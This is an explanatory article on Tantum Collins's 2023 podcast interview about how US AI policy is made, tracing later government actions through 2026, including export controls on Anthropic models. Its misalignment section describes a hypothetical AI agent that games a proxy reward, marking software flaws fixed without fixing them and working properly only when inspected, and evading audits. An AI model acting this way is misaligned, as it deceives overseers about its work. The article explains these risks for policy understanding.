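# Tantum Collins on the 80,000 Hours Podcast: how US government AI policy gets made

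## The interview and the man interviewed

Small advisory staffs around the president, large federal departments, and Congress all make US policy on artificial intelligence. Outsiders can read the resulting executive orders and technical standards, but they rarely learn how the work gets done, because serving officials seldom discuss it on the record. Tantum (Teddy) Collins, an AI researcher and former official, discussed it in a long interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2023. He had worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind and then at the White House, where he later took another job.

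80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, and its podcast often covers catastrophic risks from AI. Rob Wiblin hosted the interview and Keiran Harris produced it. *Tantum Collins on what he’s learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) was released as episode 166 on 12 October 2023, with about three hours of audio and a transcript. Wiblin told listeners that he tends to avoid guests in policy roles because they usually can't share the interesting things they know. The interview covered Chinese AI research, citizens' assemblies, immigration, security clearances and, at the end, panpsychism (the view that almost everything is conscious to some degree).

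Wiblin and Collins recorded the interview in London about three months before its release. Wiblin describes OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing power to aligning superintelligent systems, made in early July 2023, as a few days old. Britain's November 2023 AI safety summit was still being planned. So "now" and "recently" in the transcript mean mid-2023, about eight months after ChatGPT launched.

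Wiblin asked mostly about worst cases, and he and Collins assumed listeners knew some terms. An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. AI could contribute to one through misuse, when people use a system to do harm, such as making a biological weapon, or through misalignment, when a system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Alignment is the effort to prevent misalignment. Both worries centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The job Collins was about to start also focused on these models.

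### From DeepMind to the National Security Council

Collins came to AI from the study of organisations. He has degrees in global affairs from Yale and international relations from Cambridge, and he studied philosophy of science at the London School of Economics. He and the retired general Stanley McChrystal co-wrote the bestseller *Team of Teams*, on why technological change calls for new organisational structures. He then spent five and a half years at DeepMind, though he says he knew almost nothing about AI when he arrived. He held several roles there, including research scientist, and finished as research lead of a team called Meta-Research.

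That team applied machine learning to running the laboratory itself. Collins told Wiblin he started from the idea that intuition is enough to match colleagues to projects and to one another in a group of a few dozen people, but not in a group of a thousand. His colleague Adam Liska built a tool that recommended research papers. It took data from the internal project-management system on what each person was working on, converted that into an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for similar topics), and looked for newly posted papers with similar embeddings. Another tool suggested lunch partners who had related interests but had never worked together.

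Collins had limited evidence that these projects worked. He said researchers clicked through to the recommended papers at a high rate and praised the tool, but DeepMind was too small for the kind of controlled comparison that a consumer product allows. The lunch scheme stopped when Covid arrived. People reported enjoying it, though he conceded that they may simply like having lunch with each other. He is fairly careful in what he claims for his own projects, which makes his account of the government's more credible.

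He also held a nonresident fellowship at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. In 2021 he joined the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president on science and technology, and stayed about twelve months. The podcast and *Tantum Collins*, a profile by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, both give his title as Assistant Director for Technology Strategy. The GovAI profile adds that he oversaw issues related to AI and national security. *Tantum Collins*, a biography by his publisher, Penguin Random House, gives the title as Assistant Director for Technology Policy.

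Collins sat on OSTP's national security team, which OSTP described as covering supply chains, export and investment controls, the scientific workforce, and the reduction of catastrophic risks from nuclear, biological, cyber and autonomous technologies. He mentions coordinating with the European Union on AI, researching Chinese capabilities, and working on high-skilled immigration, which he knew basically nothing about before he took the job. He calls the daily work "very operational" and not deeply philosophical.

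His second White House job was at the National Security Council (NSC), whose staff coordinates foreign and security policy for the president. He was Director for Technology and National Security there from 2023 to 2025, according to the author's note in *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), an essay he later wrote with Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI. Director is a staff rank on the NSC, less senior than it sounds, and other people have held the same title. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that Garrett Berntsen, a data official on loan from the State Department, was given it. Collins spoke to Wiblin before starting this job, so nothing in the interview draws on it.

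He probably had the most influence during his NSC years, but there is little public evidence of what he did there. In a first-person profile on a funding tracker, Founder Lodge's *Inherent* (2026), he says he helped establish the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also says he co-wrote the first US national security memorandum on AI. Both claims are plausible for someone in his post, but they don't show how large his share of the work was.

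After leaving government, he wrote *The Bitter Struggle* (Penguin Random House) with Buchanan, about the contest between democracies and their rivals over AI. He also went back to research, and is now chief executive of a startup, Inherent. The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026) reported that Inherent is a London laboratory that pairs human scientists with self-improving AI agents, and that several of its founders also came from DeepMind.

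### The research he put aside

Before the NSC job interrupted his plans, Collins had tentatively accepted an academic fellowship for the coming year to study whether machine learning could help governments to be more democratic. GovAI identifies the fellowship as a place at Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center. Collins explained the idea to Wiblin by analogy with AI safety. It matters more that citizens steer a state as the state becomes more capable, just as it matters more that an AI system has the right goals as the system becomes more capable.

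His rough measure compares the number of decisions a government makes with the richness of the binding guidance it gets from the public. Governments make far more decisions than they once did. An eighteenth-century state barely knew what was going on in most of its territory, while a modern one runs schools, hospitals and pensions. The public's guidance has hardly become richer, because people vote about as often as they did generations ago and a ballot carries very little information. In information theory, a choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits, so a vote between two candidates carries one bit and a vote among four carries two. Someone who picks one of four candidates every four years supplies half a bit a year. Ranking all four helps only somewhat, since there are 24 possible orders and log₂ 24 is about 4.6.

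AI could widen this gap from the government's side by helping officials predict better, monitor more and control systems that are too complicated for them to manage today. Here Collins mainly feared autocratic lock-in, in which autocracies gain strength relative to democracies and become very hard to dislodge. He did not expect the US or Britain to turn autocratic in the medium term, but he did complain that they were passing up chances to become both more effective and more democratic.

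AI could also let citizens express more than a ballot allows. A voter might discuss her hopes with a system that shows her what life might look like under different policies and records the preferences she ends up with. A rule chosen in advance would then combine everyone's answers, for instance by maximising average welfare or by favouring the worst off. Collins calls the attraction "scalable nuance". Ten neighbours can discuss a question thoroughly, and machine learning might let millions do the same.

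The measure is debatable, because citizens also write letters, sue, protest and comment on draft regulations, and any one of those carries far more than two bits. Collins allows for "some exceptions". But a ballot is binding, since the loser has to leave office. That supports his argument in one way, because the binding channel does carry little information. It also exposes a gap in the remedy, because a machine that collects every citizen's views at length gives none of them more power unless something obliges the government to act on those views.

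Collins had plenty of doubts himself. Anyone can understand that the candidate with the most votes wins, yet many Americans refused to accept the 2020 result. He thought a system that converses with voters and then announces an outcome would be much easier to disbelieve. Wiblin pressed the point by asking how voters would know if someone swapped in a machine that chats attentively with everybody and always returns the same answer. Collins replied that people trust aircraft and legal codes they don't understand, but he did not claim that this settles the question.

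Some difficulties would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. Much of the law in force reflects the wishes of dead legislators, because a parliament is too slow to reconsider all of it. If software could keep every statute in line with the views of people now alive, a society would face choices that practical limits have so far spared it. It would have to decide whether it wants such constant updating, and whether children, non-citizens and future generations get a say.

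He was also sceptical of neat separations between values and facts. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed "futarchy", in which voters elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets then pick the policies most likely to raise it. Collins liked this division of labour in principle but thought it nearly hopeless in practice, because people want most things partly for their own sake and partly as a means to something else, and seldom know how much of each. He thought people needed conversation to work that out. Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a question together and hear from experts, already provide this without any new technology, and he wanted more of them. He told Wiblin that describing democracy as a problem of data compression was almost certainly "a reductive and inaccurate depiction".

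Part of this programme was published. Collins mentioned that he was still working with former DeepMind colleagues on using language models for large-scale deliberation, and a "Teddy Collins" is listed as an author from outside the company on Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* while he was at the NSC. The researchers trained an AI mediator to read group members' opinions on a political or social issue, draft a statement they might share, and revise it in response to their criticisms. Across 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together afterwards. Successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position, and the findings held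 up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population.

This is good evidence that software can help people find words they agree on, which is one part of the idea. It isn't evidence on the harder part, whether a government would then be bound by those words. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepted the results as statistically sound but argued that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation and that there are limits to automating a core democratic process. Several of the system's designers were also cautious. Their follow-up paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, says such tools could widen participation, treat participants more equally and improve the quality of discussion, but concludes that empirical, technical and theoretical advances are still needed.

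### The view from one office

The interview's account of how government handles AI is one man's recollection. Collins opened by saying that he spoke as a private citizen and that nothing he said reflected the US government's position. He later said his knowledge came from the "sliver" of government he had seen. He had spent a year on one team in one White House office and had picked up other information from colleagues elsewhere.

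Collins had been out of government for about six months when he spoke, so he left at roughly the time ChatGPT appeared. He knew from direct experience how offices divide their work and how information travels between them, but he observed the mood among officials in 2023, when attention to AI rose steeply, from outside. He generally said when he knew less about a topic. When asked who could step in if an AI company lost control of a dangerous system, he warned Wiblin that he had done no direct work on the question and was recalling a paper he had read.

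Collins was unusually free to talk, but he could not disclose classified material, and within weeks he would be working alongside people in the institutions he was describing, which gave him a reason to be tactful. Wiblin acknowledged that he hears constantly from people worried about extinction and so has a very unrepresentative picture of opinion. He also disclosed that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the same risks, was among the biggest donors to 80,000 Hours. Questions about catastrophe therefore take up a larger share of the three-hour interview than they would have of an ordinary week at OSTP.

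Congress, which writes the statutes and sets the budgets of nearly every agency Collins names, is the largest gap in his account. He gave no congressional briefings while at the White House and said he knew almost nothing about the legislature beyond news coverage. He believed that both chambers had some kind of committee or group on AI but was not clear what they did.

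## Who in the US government is responsible for AI

Wiblin suggested that nobody in the US government seemed to have the job of thinking about AI as a whole, and Collins agreed. In mid-2023, many offices handled some part of the subject, but none coordinated the others. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested in testimony that the government create a new AI agency. Collins didn't know whether that would happen.

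Collins attributed the gap to the way government had grown. Departments formed around issue areas such as defence or energy, and AI is general enough to affect nearly all of them. Current AI was also new to officials, because the past decade of progress in machine learning had happened mostly without their involvement. The government built nuclear weapons itself, so it already had people and powers for managing them, but it had no comparable start with AI.

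### The map in 2023

Collins describes several White House teams that worked on AI. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had a small group that worked only on AI, a science and society team, and the national security team that Collins belonged to. These three teams often worked together, though each had its own priorities. The National Security Council (NSC) had a technology team that also dealt with AI.

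Collins said OSTP's staff did slower, longer-range work, such as a big plan for how the government should fund the search for a cure for some disease. NSC staff worked closer to the decisions of senior leaders, which gave them more immediate influence, but they spent more time reacting and less time thinking ahead. Collins called these "huge generalisations", and he had worked at only one of the two offices when he made them.

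Outside the White House, the Energy Department surprised Collins most, because he had assumed it dealt with wind farms. It runs the national laboratories and much of the country's nuclear development and security, which gives it a very large budget and a lot of authority. The National Science Foundation funds AI research, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies run their own AI projects, and Congress has put AI provisions into some enormous bills.

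Collins also listed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and said it "does regulatory stuff". This was imprecise, because NIST develops standards and measurement methods, and companies are free to ignore its AI guidance. Collins knew this, since he had told Wiblin earlier that much of NIST's guidance is not legally binding.

### Guidance that binds nobody

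Offices like these mostly produce documents. OSTP's science and society team wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in 2022, which describes what people should be able to expect from automated systems, such as protection from algorithmic discrimination. No company has to comply with it. Collins liked the Blueprint very much but suspected that its aims would eventually need legal force. When Wiblin asked whether that had been the plan all along, Collins said he knew some people who hoped for it and others who would rather leave things to the market, and he wasn't aware of an agreed government position. He also said the Blueprint covers everyday harms from existing systems and almost entirely leaves out the alignment of superintelligent ones.

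NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary too, but Collins said many companies had found it very helpful. He asked Wiblin to picture someone who handles compliance at a mid-sized company and wants to use AI responsibly. She searches online and finds a thousand papers on AI ethics, some about the duties of users and some about the "paperclipper", a hypothetical superintelligence that turns the world into paperclips. NIST's framework gives her a list of boxes to check, and her company can say that it checked them. Such guidance can change what companies do if they already want to behave well, but officials can't use it to compel companies that don't.

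### Who could stop an AI company

Wiblin then asked who would have the authority to stop a company in an emergency. He imagined a medium-sized disaster, caused by a rogue AI or by someone misusing one, after which nearly everyone agreed that the government had to get into the laboratories and lock the software down.

Collins said the responsible agency would depend on the kind of incident. If an AI agent broke into a water company's computers, this would at first be a cyberattack. The FBI investigates intrusions, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves. If the agent got into a military network, the National Security Agency (NSA) would take over much of the work.

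If the agent also changed the chemicals in the water and people fell ill, the incident would involve physical harm, and Collins said responsibility might fall to anyone from the local fire department to the FBI or the National Guard. Different people would be in charge because the damage was different, even though the software and its developer were the same. None of them is responsible for supervising the company that built the agent.

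Collins thought the necessary powers probably existed but were "totally fragmented", because nobody had designed them with AI in mind. He was fairly optimistic that officials could do something in an emergency, after some initial confusion about which powers to use and who should coordinate. He agreed with Wiblin that a willing company would make everything easier, since the two sides could simply talk.

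One candidate was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies to do certain work for national defence. The Act dates from 1950, so Collins was mistaken in recalling that the government had used it to make car manufacturers produce military equipment in the Second World War, but he was right that Trump had invoked it to get ventilators made during Covid. He had read an analysis that concluded the government probably couldn't use the Act to force AI companies to do particular research or to stop doing it.

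President Biden put the Act to a milder use in the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), signed 18 days after the episode came out. He relied on it to make developers of the most powerful models report the results of their safety tests. Requiring a company to report is much less than requiring it to stop, so the order didn't resolve Collins's doubt. But it did give officials information they would need before deciding to stop anything. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. White House officials boast in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that he eliminated Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" as soon as he returned to office.

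### The division of work in June 2026

Trump's administration began working seriously on AI security after the AI company Anthropic built Mythos, a Claude model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A companion memorandum, NSPM-11, covers AI in the national security agencies.

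Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under one clause, this part of the order does not authorize a mandatory licensing scheme.

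Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, published *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide to the new arrangements, that month. Several of the main offices in the guide are missing from the list Collins gave in 2023.

| Body | Collins's account, 2023 | Role in June 2026, from Horizon and the order |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP | Long-range plans; several teams interested in AI | Advises on the classified test; co-leads a plan for national security computing |
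| NSC | Technology team close to senior decisions | Very small part in the order; the national security adviser reviews some work under NSPM-11 |
| NIST | Voluntary standards | Advises on the classified test; its centre CAISI tests models by agreement with developers |
| Energy Department | National laboratories and nuclear security | High-security computing and an AI test range |
| Defense Department | AI projects of its own | Reviews its rules on autonomous weapons; its NSA decides which models are "covered" |
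| Intelligence agencies | AI projects of their own | The director of national intelligence leads the gathering of intelligence on foreign AI |
| Treasury | Not on his list | Runs a clearinghouse for software flaws; co-leads the classified test |
| CISA | Not on his list | Directs the defence of civilian federal networks; co-leads the classified test |
| National Cyber Director | Not on his list | Reportedly led much of the drafting of the order |

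The Treasury's growing role is the biggest change. Horizon notes that the department had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent got involved because he feared what Mythos could do to banks. An emergency in another field would bring in other offices. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, expects a comparable shock in biology, which would bring in the offices that handle biological incidents.

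The NSC used to be central to work on new technology that involved several departments, but it has lost influence. Horizon cites reporting that the NSC's cyber staff were not central to drafting the June order. It adds that the order gives the NSC no role, which is a slight overstatement because CISA has to consult the national security adviser before issuing its directives. The adviser, Marco Rubio, is also secretary of state.

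Collins's comparison of OSTP with the NSC is therefore out of date. It may still describe the habits of the two staffs, but neither was making the main decisions in June 2026. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* named Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, among the people in charge "for now". Its sources also described a feud between Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent and his allies, who thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough.

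### The takedown of Fable and Mythos

That same month the government did stop a company from offering its models, so the episode is the best available test of Collins's answer to Wiblin. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against its use for hacking. A US company then warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Axios reported that the company was Amazon and its contact in government was Bessent.

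The order to act came from a different department. On 12 June Lutnick signed a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the powers Lutnick used. They came from export-control law, which Collins hadn't mentioned in his answer to Wiblin, not from the Defense Production Act. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce tell a company it needs a licence because its product might reach military-intelligence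 users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Just Security, Commerce has fairly regularly sent these notices, which lawyers call "is informed" letters, to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Lutnick's use of these powers was much more doubtful. The military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, while his letter covered foreigners from everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the more basic problem of whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. US law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. But someone using Fable sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. In 2016 Commerce itself explained that potential access alone doesn't count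 as a release.

Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own system on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay makes the good counterargument that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations still don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had for years treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and that a bill to extend the controls to remote access was still pending in Congress. But the firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

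Other laws would not have worked better. The essay considers the Treasury's sanctions powers, which already cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which might include a model's written output. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, from Tech Policy Press, describes export rules being applied to technologies they suit badly. Collins anticipated a similar problem when he said that nobody had designed the relevant powers around AI.

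The confusion he predicted also occurred. A person close to Anthropic told reporters, in a story carried by the Miami Herald, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, the government blocked the model three days after a release it had approved. The claim comes from Anthropic's side of the dispute, but it would be consistent with one office testing models and another controlling exports. The letter came ten days after the order that contained the clause against mandatory licensing. The two don't legally conflict, because the clause limits only one section of the order, but Anthropic still ended up needing a licence.

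The dispute lasted 18 days. In *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress questioned Commerce's use of its powers. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Users began to regain access on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

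Collins was right that officials would find some power to use, but it was narrower than what Wiblin had in mind. Lutnick's letter restricted foreigners' access, and Americans lost theirs only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart quickly enough. The letter didn't stop the company's American staff from working on the models or training new ones. Officials also persuaded another developer to limit a release without a legal order. On 26 June, that developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

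### A coordinator at last

By autumn the White House was trying to fill the gap that Collins and Wiblin had discussed. On 29 September 2026 Trump issued another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), alongside a voluntary agreement with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. Within days Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a task force under Clayton had 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities. More than three years after Wiblin asked who was responsible for AI, the task force must also determine what the federal government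 is responsible for, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026).

Clayton has a hard job. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described a cabinet split into hostile factions that the task force would have to reconcile. The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), but it did not include CISA. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that this could hurt its work with the operators of critical infrastructure. Wiles had coordinated AI policy among the departments for eight months, but coordination that depends on one person's standing with the president can end when that person leaves. She is no longer chief of staff, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* described an administration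 trying to replace what it had lost in a series of staff changes.

Government testing of AI is in worse shape. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The government's own testing body, CAISI, had meanwhile stopped publishing its research. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no permanent head, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently begun supervising it informally (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Some critics fear that officials will now tone down its findings to please the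 industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

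## How technical concerns are put to officials

Officials hear far more warnings than they can act on, and in Collins's account they take up a risk when it resembles one they already work on. By mid-2023, misuse of AI resembled two familiar risks, cyberattacks and attacks with biological or chemical weapons. The US government had spent decades tracking which foreign states could make such weapons and which wanted to. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it also invested heavily in watching terrorist groups, and Covid was a reminder of the damage a pandemic can do. When an adviser asked whether terrorists could use an AI model to make a pathogen, the government already employed people to answer that question.

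Misalignment was harder to present to officials. Researchers often explain it with the paperclipper thought experiment, and Collins thought a policymaker who first heard of the problem that way would probably not take it seriously. He thought officials could still be receptive to the underlying worry, since many cared about particular failures, such as a system that turned out racist though nobody intended it, or a chatbot that didn't do quite what its user asked. Far fewer would have agreed that alignment in general should be a priority.

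Wiblin thought it sensible that governments had started with misuse, which looked likely to become serious within a few years. The Treasury's interest in Mythos in 2026 also fits Collins's claim, because it arose from the danger to banks, which were already part of the Treasury's remit.

### Misalignment without the paperclips

Collins makes misalignment familiar by comparing it to a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to pursue your aims instead of their own. Voters have this problem with politicians, as do managers with staff. He calls it almost a perennial challenge of democracies.

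He combined it with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. A manager wants useful analysis, which is hard to measure, so she counts reports and rewards analysts who write many. At first the count is a fair guide, because busy analysts tend to be productive. Then the analysts learn to write short, empty reports, and the count rises while the analysis gets worse. AI developers run the same risk when they train a system to score well on a measure that only approximates what they want.

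The following example is constructed, since Collins didn't work through a full translation for Wiblin. A lab researcher might write that an agent trained by reinforcement learning on a proxy reward could learn a policy that diverges from the intended objective out of distribution, and that evaluations may miss this if the agent can distinguish testing from deployment. An official who defends government networks would struggle to find anything in this to act on.

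The researcher could start by giving the official the example of a contractor. A department wants secure computers and pays the contractor for every software flaw it marks as fixed. The contractor learns that marking flaws as fixed is quicker than fixing them, so it does the real work only in weeks when inspectors visit. The researcher could then replace the contractor with an AI system that has the administrator passwords and works on thousands of machines at once. The official can ask who checks the actual repairs, whether the system can tell an inspection from an ordinary day, and who can cut off its access. The example keeps most of the technical content, because the payments stand for the proxy reward and the inspections for the evaluations.

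Comparing an AI system to a contractor understates the scale of the danger. A contractor can be sued or fired, and can do only limited damage before somebody notices. An official who hears only this comparison could reasonably conclude that ordinary audits will be enough, when many researchers are worried because a very capable system might evade them. The comparison also misidentifies the source of the problem, because a contractor arrives with its own interests, while an AI system gets its goals from the same training that was supposed to give it the developer's. Wiblin offered a harsher comparison that better reflects the scale of the danger, a military coup, in which soldiers who have all the weapons and different aims from the government may simply take over. Collins accepted it as another case of the same problem.

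### The rules, and two tests of them

Collins described San Francisco and Washington as speaking different languages, and suggested that language models could be tuned to explain a technical idea to, for example, a trained lawyer. He advised technical experts to read political news and policy documents to learn how officials describe things, and to cut jargon and the philosophical abstraction that is well received elsewhere. He also advised them to connect their point to domestic and foreign interests that their listeners already care about.

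He also wanted experts to warn officials how fast research changes. A few years earlier, most frontier work had used deep reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, often in simulated worlds. By 2023 the public equated AI with large language models. Collins feared that a law written on that assumption could be out of date within two years. The June 2026 order partly avoids this problem because it selects models by how well they carry out cyberattacks.

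In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, ran an experiment with an AI think tank in which they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics, which made six versions. One story concerned growing rivalry between the US and China, and another the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

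The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on links in the emails, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance. Their paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023), reports that engagement was 28% higher than in the control group for expert information and 34% higher for stories. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so they don't mean that a third of legislators responded. Emails about ethics did as well as those about competition. Offices in states with little experience of AI legislation engaged more, and so did those in better-resourced legislatures.

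This supports Collins's preference for the concrete, with some qualifications. Both stories were about real events, so the experiment can't show how a legislator would react to a hypothetical superintelligence. Expert information also worked, which suggests that technical people needn't turn everything into an anecdote. The experiment also measured clicks, which are weak evidence of how legislators would vote. Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring decisions when he briefed about 75 legislators in a Southern state in person. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, chose four at random for each legislator, and looked for changes in their positions. His interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, is titled *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, which is the optimistic conclusion.

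Officials may not understand a technical concern even when it is framed well, as Austin Carson found. Carson runs SeedAI, a Washington nonprofit, and from about 2017 he had been thinking about what happens when several language models interact while advising military commanders. Carson (2025), in *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government*, recalled choosing a "contested environment", where hostile hackers attack a system in every way they can, because it is the hardest security test available. He put the question into a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Collins recommends this sort of translation, but at first it failed. Most people in Congress didn't know what Carson was talking about.

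Carson aimed the amendment at DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency. It nearly passed, but DARPA objected because its staff like to choose their own problems. In the third year the Senate held its AI Insight Forums, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked one participant for his "p(doom)", his estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. By then officials had started to think about AI agents, but DARPA was still unhappy with the amendment, so Carson redirected it to the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office, and it passed. It required a report, which gave the office up to a year to think before acting.

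Carson later learned that DARPA had meanwhile started a programme on the subject without telling him. He credits three years of pressure, and he may be right, but DARPA's staff could also have reached the idea themselves, as he says they prefer to. His account is better evidence that an advocate needs to know an agency's habits and begin years before the subject becomes fashionable. Schumer's question suggests that talk of catastrophe had become more acceptable in Washington within months of Collins's interview.

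### Selling safety as a contest with China

Collins's example of appealing to an official's interests was competition with China. An expert could argue that leading the world in AI safety would bring a country scientific prestige and a reputation for reliable services. He said officials who might otherwise dismiss the idea as techno-utopianism will listen "if you are willing to cheapen yourself a little bit". He warned against taking this too far but didn't specify a limit.

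The advice is awkward because earlier in the interview he had criticised how many Americans picture China. He thought the term "arms race" was only partly accurate. The two countries led the world in AI, and people in both argued that slowing down meant losing. But private laboratories did most of the work, much of it in the open, and Western laboratories worried more about one another than about Chinese ones. American and Chinese researchers were also each other's most frequent foreign collaborators on AI, and their collaboration had grown faster since 2010 than almost any other two countries' had.

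He also objected to several caricatures of China, such as the idea that it copies and can't innovate. Chinese researchers published more AI papers than Americans and had recently overtaken them even in the most-cited 1% of papers. Collins cited the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who argues that China is relatively good at inventing technologies and relatively bad at spreading them through its economy, the reverse of the usual view. Collins also disputed that Chinese companies simply obey the state. He described fierce competition between them and read Xi Jinping's crackdown on technology firms as a sign that their aims had diverged from the party's, another principal-agent problem. He rejected the idea that nobody in China worries about AI safety. He was not naive about the Chinese government, and pointed out that it had spent more on internal security than on defence for years.

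An expert who gets officials' attention by invoking China can't control how they use the argument. In May 2025, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" to justify selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the administration for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. On that view, any delay for testing means falling behind. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, argue that neither country gains from an unchecked race, because engineered pathogens and autonomous cyberattacks would threaten both wherever they began.

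Collins could reply that he proposed a contest in safety, which rewards caution. That works as long as safety measures don't slow development much. When safety and speed conflict, an official who has accepted that beating China comes first will probably choose speed, and scientific prestige is a weak incentive compared with military advantage. The Schiffs' experiment also suggests that the China argument is often unnecessary, at least with state legislators, who responded just as well to ethical arguments.

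Collins followed his own advice in the essay he wrote with Buchanan for the November/December 2025 issue of Foreign Affairs, subtitled "What America Needs to Win the Innovation Race". Buchanan and Collins propose a bargain in which the government helps AI companies get electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies, and the companies help the government understand AI and use it for national security. They cite Anthropic's estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about what Argentina uses, and note that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Buchanan discloses in the essay that he advises Anthropic, which would benefit from such a bargain.

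Near the end, the paper describes a lone user who engineers a deadly pathogen, and "catastrophic accidents" that happen when algorithms take actions their creators didn't intend. These are the risks of misuse and misalignment, though the paper doesn't use the word "misalignment" or the paperclip example. It accepts that the government might have to regulate heavily even if that slows innovation. It also compares AI to the American railways, where rules on air brakes and couplings made trains both safer and faster, which is a clever way to present regulation to people who want to win.

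The essay omits much of what Collins told Wiblin about China, including the joint research and the Chinese researchers who worry about safety. He wrote it two years later with a co-author, so he may have changed his mind. Still, it gives readers little reason to doubt that there is a race, a claim he had called half true.

### Policies that many camps could accept

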